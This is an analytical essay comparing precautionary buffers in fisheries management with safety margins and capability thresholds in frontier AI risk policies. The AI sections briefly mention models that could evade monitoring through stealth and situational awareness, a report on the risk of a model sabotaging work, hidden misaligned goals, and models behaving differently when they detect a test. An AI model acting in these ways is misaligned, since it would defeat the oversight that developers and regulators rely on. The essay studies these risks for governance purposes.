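The change makes sense if warmer water has permanently reduced the survival of young flounder, because the old target is then out of reach and managers would have to keep the fishery closed with no benefit. But if few young survive because there are few parents, managers who use the new target are treating the damage from overfishing as normal. Limits that ICES sets at the lowest observed biomass have the same weakness. Revisions can also make thresholds more cautious, which is partly why western Atlantic sailfish was added to the US overfished list in 2024.

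Even a real recovery does not prove that a buffer caused it, because managers have also used other measures. The European Commission credits the improvement in the Northeast Atlantic to better monitoring and limits on fishing effort, as well as to catch limits that follow scientific advice. US managers have also closed areas to fishing and given individual boats their own quotas.

Melnychuk and colleagues tried to separate the effects of six such measures. Groundfish stocks managed with a control rule that included a limit reference point were, on average, in about the same condition as stocks without one. Fishing exceeded its target somewhat less under the rules, which is what a buffer should achieve. However, the comparison is observational. On the US west coast, managers generally adopted the rules after boats had already depleted some stocks, which makes the rules look less effective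 than they may have been. Most of the stocks were also in little danger, since boats fished them at only 40% of the target rate on average.

### Atlantic herring and the vanishing forecast

New England's records allow a more direct test. The council often sets catches for three years, then replaces the third year's figures when a new assessment arrives. That year then has two estimates of the OFL, and the original ABC should be below both. The table shows five cases, in tonnes.

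| Stock and year | OFL as first projected | ABC first set | OFL as re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic herring, 2021 | 59,788 | 16,131 | 23,423 |
| Atlantic herring, 2023 | 44,600 | 8,767 | 29,138 |
| Atlantic herring, 2025 | 40,727 | 28,181 | 20,802 |
| Winter flounder, 2023 | 1,438 | 456 | 1,186 |
| Georges Bank yellowtail flounder, 2026 | Unknown | 200 | 57 |

The 2024 assessment cut the 2025 OFL for herring by half, to 20,802 tonnes, which left the ABC of 28,181 tonnes 35% above it. The buffer had looked generous because the ABC was 31% below the previous OFL, which corresponds to a P* of 0.15 if σ is 0.36.

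The new assessment came in time for the council to lower the ABC to 8,587 tonnes before boats could catch the original amount. But the correction also cut the legal catch limit for 2025 by 81%, from a planned 23,961 tonnes to 4,566.

The forecasts for 2021 and 2023 had also been far too high, but the ABC still stayed below the new OFL in both years. The council's scientific committee had distrusted the forecast for the third year and repeated the second year's ABC instead of raising it. This left the ABC at 27% of the OFL in 2021 and 20% in 2023. In 2022 the committee again doubted the forecast and considered a constant catch, but it followed the control rule. Repeating the 2024 figure of 23,409 tonnes in 2025 would still have exceeded the new OFL, but only by 13%.

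All three herring forecasts predicted that the stock would recover, and all three were too high. On average, the OFL forecast for the third year was about twice the later estimate. The 2018 assessment, for example, projected that the OFL would almost double between 2019 and 2021, from 30,668 to 59,788 tonnes. The stock did not recover, and the next assessment's OFL projection started at 23,423 tonnes.

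The 2024 assessment also projects that the limit will rise, to 31,075 tonnes in 2027. For that year the committee recommended an ABC of 17,187 tonnes, and the council chose 13,165 tonnes, the same as for 2026. If this forecast is also double the true value, the true limit is about 15,500 tonnes, which is below the committee's recommendation but above the amount the council chose.

According to the assessments, boats were not overfishing herring in 2019, 2021 or 2023, but the spawning stock was at 29%, 21% and 26% of its target. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Status of the Stocks Overview* (2026) still classed the stock as overfished in July 2026. Reviewers were due to examine a new assessment that August.

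Forecasts for yellowtail flounder off southern New England have had similar problems. In 2022, scientists projected that the OFL would rise from 55 tonnes in 2023 to 345 in 2025. The next assessment put the 2026 OFL at 46 tonnes. The error did no harm because the committee had kept the ABC at 40 tonnes throughout. In 2025, the committee warned against basing catches on "paper fish", meaning year classes that have been forecast but not yet observed.

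For yellowtail on Georges Bank, further offshore, the council had no estimate of the overfishing limit until 2025, so it based the acceptable biological catch on survey results. The 200 tonnes planned for 2026 turned out to be three and a half times the new overfishing limit. Boats caught only 22 tonnes in 2025, so this error also mattered little.

Five cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, especially since three of them concern the same stock. The later estimates may also be too high. But the cases in which the ABC held up had buffers of 68% to 80%, much larger than US councils usually apply for scientific uncertainty alone.

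### Why bias defeats a buffer for random error

With a σ of 0.36 and a P* of 0.40, a council sets the ABC for the invented cod at 18,900 tonnes, below the estimated OFL of 20,700. This ABC has the intended 40% risk of exceeding the true OFL only if the assessment is right on average.

Now suppose assessments of this stock usually come out 20% too high. The middle of the range for the true OFL is then 20,700/1.2, or 17,250 tonnes, and the ABC is above it. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, the probability of overfishing is

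Φ(ln(18,900/17,250)/0.36) = Φ(0.25) = 60%

The buffer lowered the catch by 9%, too little to offset an estimate that is 20% too high. The table gives the probability for larger biases and more cautious councils.

| Typical overestimate | P* = 0.40 | P* = 0.25 | P* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| 20% | 60% | 43% | 13% |
| 50% | 81% | 67% | 30% |
| 100% | 95% | 89% | 61% |

With a bias as large as that of the herring forecasts, even a P* of 0.05 fails more often than not.

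More precise surveys can make the problem worse. If they halve σ to 0.18 but leave the 20% bias in place, the formula cuts the buffer from 9% to less than 5%, and the probability of overfishing rises from 60% to 78%.

Scientists who know the bias can remove it before they apply the buffer. Dividing the ABC by 1.2 gives 15,750 tonnes and brings the risk back to 40%. This is why the ICES study group of 2002 wanted to set buffers from past errors. But the correction works only if the bias stays the same from one assessment to the next and the correction is applied to the part of the calculation that is wrong. In 2020 and 2022, New England scientists lowered their herring biomass estimates to allow for past overestimates, but their forecasts were still too high, probably because fewer young fish joined the stock than they had assumed.

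### Do assessments overestimate stocks in general?

Edgar and colleagues found the same pattern as in New England in data on 230 stocks around the world. According to GEOMAR's summary of their work, *Fisheries Research Overestimates Fish Stocks* (2024), assessments often overestimated both the number of fish and the speed of recovery. The errors were largest for stocks already depleted by fishing, some of which appeared to be recovering while they were still declining. Edgar and colleagues also concluded that almost a third of the stocks that FAO classes as fished at the maximum sustainable level are overfished. The number of overfished stocks that have collapsed, meaning that less than a tenth of the original biomass is left, is probably 85% higher than earlier estimates.

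Rainer Froese of GEOMAR, a marine research institute in Kiel, Germany, and Daniel Pauly of the University of British Columbia wrote a commentary on the study. They blamed the complexity of the models, some of which have more than 40 parameters. Scientists cannot measure many of these, so they reuse values that worked before, which can bias the results towards what the modellers expect. Froese and Pauly called for simpler models and for lower estimates when in doubt.

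If errors are largest for depleted stocks, they undermine the rules meant to protect those stocks. The ICES sliding rule, for example, cuts fishing only if scientists notice that the stock is small.

Part of the difference between depleted and healthy stocks could be a statistical effect. When researchers select stocks classed as depleted in the newest assessments, they include some whose newest estimate is too low by chance. Older estimates for those stocks will look too high even if they were unbiased. But this effect cannot explain an overestimate across all stocks.

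Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf (2025), in *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?*, cited a much more reassuring figure from a 2025 analysis of 63 ICES stocks, in which forecasts of spawning biomass differed from the next year's value by 3% on average. They work at the Thünen Institute, a German research institute involved in ICES's advisory system.

An average as small as 3% suggests that overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If so, it shows only that ICES has little bias across all stocks. A forecast 40% too high for cod and one 34% too low for sole would also average 3%. The comparison also covers only one year, and an assessment's retrospective errors often take several years to appear. ICES could therefore still be seriously overestimating some depleted stocks, though the 3% makes a large bias in its recent advice as a whole unlikely.

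### Overfishing or a changed sea

The sharpest argument over ICES's record concerns cod and herring in the western Baltic, where both stocks have collapsed. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Froese and colleagues argued that the whole management system had failed. In their account, given in GEOMAR's *Why Europe’s Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), ICES repeatedly forecast recoveries that did not happen and advised catches that were too high. The European Commission often proposed more than ICES advised, and ministers usually approved that amount or raised it. In some years the quota was larger than the stock, and boats stopped fishing before they reached the quota because the remaining fish cost more to find than they were worth.

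Froese and colleagues accept that warmer water and a lack of oxygen harmed the fish, but they think overfishing alone was enough to cause the collapse. They point out that plaice, flounder and dab, which face less fishing, stayed stable or increased in the same sea. They want an institution as independent of politics as a central bank to set catch limits that ministers may not exceed.

Zimmermann and colleagues replied that overfishing was a problem of the past, and that nutrient pollution, warming and the spread of oxygen-free water now matter more. Seals, cormorants and parasites have also increased. They thought the forecasts were too high because conditions changed faster than ever before, while models can only be based on past observations. ICES has corrected for systematic errors since 2020. From 2020 to 2023, ministers set cod quotas below the scientific advice, and they then closed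 the targeted fishery. Zimmermann and colleagues also considered the proposed institution undemocratic, because science cannot determine whether people should prefer more cod or more sprat in the sea.

The two groups also describe the general state of European stocks differently. GEOMAR says that about 70% of commercial stocks in northern EU waters are overfished, too small or collapsed. Zimmermann and colleagues say that the share of overfished stocks has fallen to almost 20%. The lower figure counts only stocks that boats are now fishing above FMSY, while the higher one also includes stocks that are small for any reason.

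Both say, however, that the western Baltic forecasts were too optimistic, though they differ over the reason. Their explanations overlap, because if a changed sea produces fewer young cod, a catch that was once sustainable becomes overfishing even if nobody has raised the quota. The comparison with flatfish supports Froese and colleagues, but not conclusively, because species differ in how they respond to heat and lack of oxygen. The closure of the cod fishery shows that lower catches alone have not quickly solved the stock's problems.

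Drouineau and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in fishing opportunities in European fisheries*, examined whether less fishing had eventually led to larger catches. They studied 92 stocks that ICES assesses, from 2013, when the EU made FMSY its target. The catches that scientists advised had risen mainly for the stocks whose fishing mortality and biomass had changed the most. Results for the other stocks were mixed, and the gains seemed to be slowing. They suggested that global environmental change may be part of the reason.

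### Catches above the advice

Fishing mortality for blue whiting has been above the FMSY of 0.32 every year since 2014, according to ICES's *Blue whiting in Northeast Atlantic and adjacent waters* (2025). This failure has little to do with scientific error. Norway, the EU, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and the UK have agreed on a long-term strategy for the stock, but Russia, one of the four largest catchers, is not a party to it. ICES predicts the year's total catch by adding up the quotas that the countries declare for themselves.

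Boats caught 1.80 million tonnes in 2024. For 2025 ICES advised no more than 1.45 million, about a fifth less. The spawning stock also shrank by about a fifth, from 5.7 to 4.5 million tonnes, so if boats had caught the advised maximum, fishing mortality would have stayed close to its 2024 level of just over 0.5. ICES estimates that it rose to 0.675, the highest on record, so boats probably caught much more than ICES advised.

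Scientific error made things worse. The 2025 assessment considerably lowered the estimates of spawning biomass for recent years, which means earlier advice had assumed too large a stock. Even a fleet that followed the advice would have fished well above FMSY.

Despite all this, blue whiting has stayed above its trigger of 2.25 million tonnes since 1997, and in 2025 it was at three times its Blim. The stock was lucky that the year classes of 2020 and 2021, which supplied much of the catch, were among the largest ever recorded. Recruitment in 2025 was less than a third as high as in those years. Blue whiting would count as a success in a tally of stocks below Blim, although countries have ignored the fishing target for more than a decade.

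### Which failures a buffer can address

The failures have four main causes, and a larger buffer helps with some much more than others.

| Cause | Example | Effect of a larger buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Biased assessment | Atlantic herring forecasts | Helps if it is larger than the bias |
| Catch above the advice | Blue whiting | Little, if countries ignore the lower figure too |
| Changed environment | Possibly Baltic cod | Gives managers more time, but cannot restore the stock |
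| Wrong limit | ICES stocks with a very low Blim | Helps only by accident, because scientists measure the buffer from the wrong point |

If poor recruitment shrinks the invented cod stock by 10% a year, a stock that starts at 1.4 times Blim, the most common ICES buffer, reaches Blim in about three years. Starting at 1.81 times Blim, the multiplier for a σ of 0.36, it takes between five and six years. If scientists assess the stock every three years and their data are a year or two old, managers with the smaller buffer may learn of the decline only after the stock has fallen below Blim. More frequent assessments would help them as much as a larger buffer.

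Catches above the scientific advice need a different remedy. A council can allow for accidental overruns by setting its target below the legal limit, as US guidelines suggest. But when countries deliberately declare quotas that add up to too much, advising a lower catch does not help, and the countries have to agree on shares. Froese's proposed ceiling, which ministers could not exceed, would deal with this problem inside the EU. US law already has such a ceiling, but it did not protect New England herring when forecasts were twice as high as they should have been, because the ceiling itself was too high.

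## 2023 to 2026: safety margins in AI risk thresholds

AI developers also have to set limits on something they measure poorly, and they have far less experience doing so than fisheries scientists. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed that developers publish policies for keeping severe risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, piloted the first such policy that September. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR later counted twelve developers that had one.

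### Limits on ability

These policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer requires further safeguards. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets its thresholds by studying how a model could contribute to severe harm, then working out the minimum ability a model would need to do so (Google DeepMind, 2024). It calls this minimum a Critical Capability Level.

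Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds.

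Neither threshold is a probability of harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary on European rules, observed that developers usually compare test results with capability thresholds instead of estimating the actual risk. They do this because they can test a model's abilities before releasing it. The probability of a catastrophe also depends on how many people would attempt one, what else they would need and how well the safeguards work, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. Fisheries scientists similarly expressed Blim in tonnes of fish, not as a probability that the fishery collapses.

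### A required margin without a size

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties. Under the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company divides each major risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be above the level the company's model has reached. The company explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable.

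When it makes this decision, the company must include a safety margin that allows for:

- changes in the source of the risk, for example if a model becomes more capable after the assessment
- errors in the assessment, including tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability
- safeguards that people bypass or disable

The code also mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments as a factor in allowing for assessment errors. This resembles the 2002 ICES proposal to set buffers using the differences between old and new stock estimates. But the code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and gives no size, formula or accepted probability of error. The 1995 UN fish stocks agreement likewise gave no number or method. Companies may express the risk itself in words such as "moderate", and they report their margins to the EU's AI Office.

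The code also has earlier triggers. Companies run quick tests at points they choose, such as after a set time or amount of training. They forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and they must act if they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that companies set their own limits on acceptable risk. It added that setting the criteria in advance prevents them from adjusting those limits just before a release. This protection is partial, because a company can still update its framework if it records and explains the change.

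### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic tested its models again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of improvements made since training.

Suppose the tests raise an alarm when effective compute reaches 1 unit, and the dangerous ability appears at 6 units. A model just below the alarm at one test could be at almost 4 units by the next, which would still leave a factor of 1.5 before the ability appears. But if the ability appears at 3 units instead, the model could gain it between tests.

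Anthropic had no reliable way to tell these cases apart. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, relying instead on observations and rough predictions. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small, but these omissions make a model look less capable than it is.

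In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the necessary size with confidence. Anthropic now had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a phrase that also appears in the policy's 2025 edition. It supported the argument with informal estimates of how much further a model might improve.

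The same revision extended the time between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of improving their tests. The change may have made each result more accurate. But a model can improve more in six months than in three, so Anthropic needed a larger buffer at the same time as it stopped specifying one.

Anthropic was more candid about its buffer than ICES was in 1998. But researchers could later check the ICES buffers against actual errors, and nobody can check Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far away" in that way.

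Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, even if this meant a pause. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead or when all its main competitors have strong safeguards. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

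*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that honesty about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Warning levels below the limit

Google DeepMind's safety margin depends on the time between tests. In 2024 it planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. The second version of its framework, from February 2025, described an "alert threshold" for these tests, a result indicating that a model may reach the critical level before the next round. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level therefore has to cover the progress that models make between rounds. Google DeepMind has to forecast that progress to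 set the gap, and a sudden jump in ability could take a model across the whole gap before the next round.

Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels to identify less extreme risks sooner. The contents list of its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes one for stealth and situational awareness, which could help a model evade monitoring. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomed the new levels but criticised the company's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

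OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses two levels of model capability, High and Critical. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development.

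The High threshold is therefore both a limit on unprotected release and an early warning of Critical. The two thresholds differ in the kind of harm they cover, and OpenAI did not derive the gap between them from the error in its tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to Critical capability. A warning is less useful if nobody has decided what to do when the danger arrives, which is why the UN fish stocks agreement requires managers to decide their response in advance.

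The closest parallel to Bpa and Blim is Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which has a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, developers can release a model and monitor it routinely. Between the lines, they need stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses it. Beyond the red line, they should suspend development or release. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assessed models under this framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

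The first edition of the assessment, in 2025, covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and self-replication. Like ICES, the laboratory separates the threshold for unacceptable harm from the threshold for action. But ICES calculated Bpa from Blim and an assumed error, while the laboratory describes its yellow lines as warning indicators and does not state the probability that a model on the safe side of a yellow line has already crossed the red line.

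### Acting without proof

Developers have also taken precautions because their tests could not exclude a danger. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage work, although its policy required a case against such risks only for models above the threshold.

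OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra, a model it had not yet released. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It based this on expert assessments and on internal tests from the previous few days, which showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity.

This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, as FAO's experts wanted to do for fishing in 1995. It also gives a larger margin when tests are poor, because poor tests rule out less. But "cannot rule out" has no agreed meaning. One developer might take precautions at a 1% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and another only at 30%. ICES, by contrast, states the level of certainty it wants, which is 95%.

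### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research combines the limit and the warning in one value, as MBAL did for fish stocks before 1998. Models meet it if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. In that case, automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

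Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly growth factor. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, two years of progress happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would be a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. The estimate is so close to the threshold that a tiny error could change the conclusion about whether the threshold was reached.

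In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Most researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

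Using a forecast makes sense because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic had acknowledged that it once identified an acceleration only afterwards. Fisheries managers likewise compare Bpa with a forecast because their data are old. However, outsiders cannot properly check Anthropic's decision, because the company withheld some of its forecasts as confidential and the filing did not state which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

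Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. Its plans for when the threshold is met include recording all critical development work, doing ambitious security research and getting an outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications when it made the disclosure.

The table compares the frameworks, including Anthropic's abandoned buffer.

| Framework | Limit | Trigger before the limit | Size of the gap | Evidence for the gap |
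|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Risk the company has defined as unacceptable | Quick tests, forecasts and a safety margin | "Appropriate", with no number | The company's own justification, which should consider past accuracy |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Alert threshold, tracked levels | Enough to give notice before the critical level | Expected progress between tests |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Capability threshold | Tests with a buffer | 6 times in effective compute | Rough predictions |
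| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Capability threshold | Model no longer "sufficiently far away" | No number | Informal estimates of further progress |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (automated research) | Twice the normal rate of progress, or replacement of research staff | Expecting a doubling before observing it | No separate gap | Forecasts, partly confidential |
| OpenAI | Critical capability | High capability, or failure to rule out Critical | One level, with no number | Judgements about kinds of harm |
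| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Red line | Yellow line | No stated probability or distance | Warning indicators for each risk |

### Capability limits or risk limits

Supporters of numerical risk limits want developers to state what probability of a given harm they will accept. A capability threshold doesn't specify this, so two developers can use the same threshold and accept very different risks if one has much better safeguards. Without an accepted probability, nobody can tell whether a safety margin is too small. Stating a number would also make the political choice about who bears the risk visible, as P* does in US fisheries when councils use it openly.

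Descriptions in words make such choices hard to see. According to its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model with harmful goals that testers have missed) is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from it. One reader might take these phrases to mean 2% and 60%, which gives a 0.8% chance that the problem exists and the safeguards fail. Another might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which gives a 4.5% chance, more than five times as high.

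Opponents reply that current estimates are too poor to support a numerical limit. Suppose an analyst estimates the risk of an attack by multiplying four quantities: the number of would-be attackers, the share with the right skills, the help a model gives them and the chance that safeguards fail. If each is typically off by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 9. If the estimate is 1 in 10,000, the true risk could easily be 1 in 1,100 or 1 in 90,000. The errors may also share a bias, for instance if models behave differently when they detect a test. And an analyst under pressure to approve a release could adjust any of the four quantities until the result is below the limit.

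In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered risk limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. As a compromise, they recommended that developers use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. The EU code allows this because it accepts risk estimates in words, numbers or a mixture of the two.

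TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported on a confidential draft of an Anthropic proposal to the US Congress. Under the draft, the government would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures define how large the harm must be, but a risk limit also needs a probability, because almost any capable model has some tiny chance of contributing to harm on that scale.

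The opponents' objection is strongest for the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can compare with a record of outcomes. It is weaker for the abilities that developers already test, because they can measure how much more capable a model turned out to be than their tests indicated, or how much faster progress was than they had forecast. Capability thresholds still require judgements about risk, because someone has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to require safeguards and how sure the developer must be that a model does not have them.

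## Applying fisheries buffers to AI risk limits

Several publications look to other fields for ways to limit AI risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* draws on nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* mentions environmental management among several sources of techniques. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) discusses permits for computing power. In the fisheries literature, *Politics, science and policy of reference points for resource management* notes that the ideas behind reference points apply more widely, and *Quantitative criteria for choosing targets and indicators for sustainable use of ecosystems* (Rossberg, Uusitalo and colleagues, 2017) extends precautionary buffers to any measurable feature of an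 ecosystem. None of these publications applies the fisheries formulas to AI, so the design below is inferred from the fisheries evidence and is not an established method.

### From a harm to a limit

A regulator would first decide how much added risk of harm to allow. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that AI must not raise, by more than a set number of percentage points, the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. Experts would then work out how capable a model must be to raise the likelihood that much. That level of capability is the limit, the counterpart of Blim.

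A buffer requires a scale that measures distance from a limit. OpenAI's definition of Critical capability in cybersecurity could serve as a limit, but it doesn't provide such a scale. A model meets the definition if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems. Nobody can tell from this definition whether a model is halfway to meeting it.

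The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, has a scale to which a fisheries buffer could be applied. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* rates models by the longest cybersecurity tasks they complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts need for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 16 minutes. Task length can double many times over, so errors on this scale are probably proportional, like errors in estimates of fish stocks. A percentage score is less suitable because the best models bunch together just below 100.

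A single scale may miss part of the danger. Rosenberg and Restrepo argued in a paper for FAO that a single limit was unlikely to protect a stock in all foreseeable circumstances, and they recommended rules that combine several thresholds. An AI regulator could likewise use several scales and act when a model reaches the trigger on any of them, though each additional scale brings more false alarms.

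### Measuring the error of AI tests

In autumn 2024, government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore gave the same reading-comprehension test to the same model, Llama-3.1 405B. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) reports scores of 82.7 ± 0.3 for the US team, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 ± 0.4 for the UK. The US team drew out more of the model's ability by writing more detailed instructions and asking it to reason step by step. The US and UK scores differ by more than twenty times the error either team stated. For fish stocks on the US west coast, Ralston and colleagues found disagreement only about twice as large as the stated error.

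On a mathematics test, a large part of the disagreement came from technical differences. The score measured by Singapore's team rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after the teams compared their code and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and allowed it different amounts of text for reasoning. σ should include such errors if a single team usually tests alone, but evaluators who routinely check each other's work in this way can leave them out.

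Some disagreement is due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports tests of three models on 15 customer-service tasks, using four scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). One model's success rate varied by 27 percentage points between scaffolds, but repeating one of the tests with the same setup changed the result by 13 points. Evaluators therefore need to run each method several times and average the results, which reduces chance variation but preserves the differences between methods.

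Suppose three teams rate the same model at 30, 40 and 54 on an invented capability scale. The standard deviation of the logarithms, σ, is about 0.3. But with only three estimates, the 95% interval for σ runs from about 0.16 to 1.9, which is too wide to be useful. If evaluators pool the results for 20 models, each tested by three teams, the interval shrinks to between 0.25 and 0.38. Ralston and colleagues pooled their 17 stocks for a similar reason.

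International cooperation could provide the repeated tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes joint tests of AI agents by testers from eight countries and the European Commission, run mainly to improve their methods. The testers also counted how often AI models and human annotators disagreed about whether an agent had passed. σ should include this kind of disagreement as well.

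Ralston and colleagues measured how far each stock assessment lay from the mean, because any assessment could be too high or too low. Tests of an AI model's abilities tend to err on the low side. A model that completes a task without cheating has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have used the wrong instructions. The highest score achieved without cheating is therefore usually closer to the truth than the mean, so the fisheries method should be changed to measure distance from that score.

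Evaluators should compare each model's first score with the best score that anyone obtains from it over the following year, much as ICES scientists proposed in 2002 for fish stocks. If the later score is typically 1.5 times the first, they should multiply new scores by 1.5 before applying any buffer. σ should then include only the scatter that remains after this correction.

The AI Security Institute's own scores are too low in this sense. It limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, to keep results comparable over time. It allowed up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and it thinks performance would improve further with more. Like a survey index for fish, a score under the lower cap shows the trend, but someone has to convert it before comparing it with a limit.

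### A worked trigger

Let the limit be 100, σ 0.3 and the accepted risk 5%. The developer keeps improving the model, so its ability doubles every six months, and three months pass between a test and the moment when new safeguards are working. The trigger is

limit × e^(−1.645σ) × 2^(−delay/doubling time)

= 100 × e^(−0.494) × e^(−0.347) = 43

The first factor is the one ICES used for Fpa, where the dangerous error is also an underestimate. The second allows for the delay, because a model that will reach 100 in three months is at 71 today. There is a 5% chance that testers will rate that model at 43 or lower.

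Delay accounts for 41% of the gap on a logarithmic scale (0.347 out of 0.841). In points, its share depends on the order of the calculation. If the allowance for error is subtracted first, taking the trigger from 100 to 61, delay lowers it by another 18 points to 43. If delay is subtracted first, it lowers the trigger by 29 points. The gap is easier to interpret in months. At this rate of progress, a model takes 7.3 months to get from 43 to 100, of which 3 months cover the delay and 4.3 cover the error.

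The table shows the trigger for other delays and rates of progress, with σ still at 0.3.

| Ability doubles every | 1 month's delay | 3 months' delay | 6 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 56 | 47 | 36 |
| 6 months | 54 | 43 | 31 |
| 4.7 months | 53 | 39 | 25 |

If developers test every three months, the six-month column applies even when safeguards take only three months. A model just below the trigger at one test can improve for another three months before the next test, so the total delay is six months and the trigger has to be 31.

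Delay matters more for AI than for most fish stocks. A stock that shrinks by 10% a year loses 19% in two years, while the model in the example improves by 41% in three months. Cutting the delay from three months to one would raise the trigger from 43 to 54. To achieve the same increase with better tests, evaluators would have to reduce σ from 0.3 to 0.16. Rossberg and colleagues treat the choice between paying for better monitoring and accepting a wider buffer as an economic decision. For AI, preparing safeguards in advance may cost less than either.

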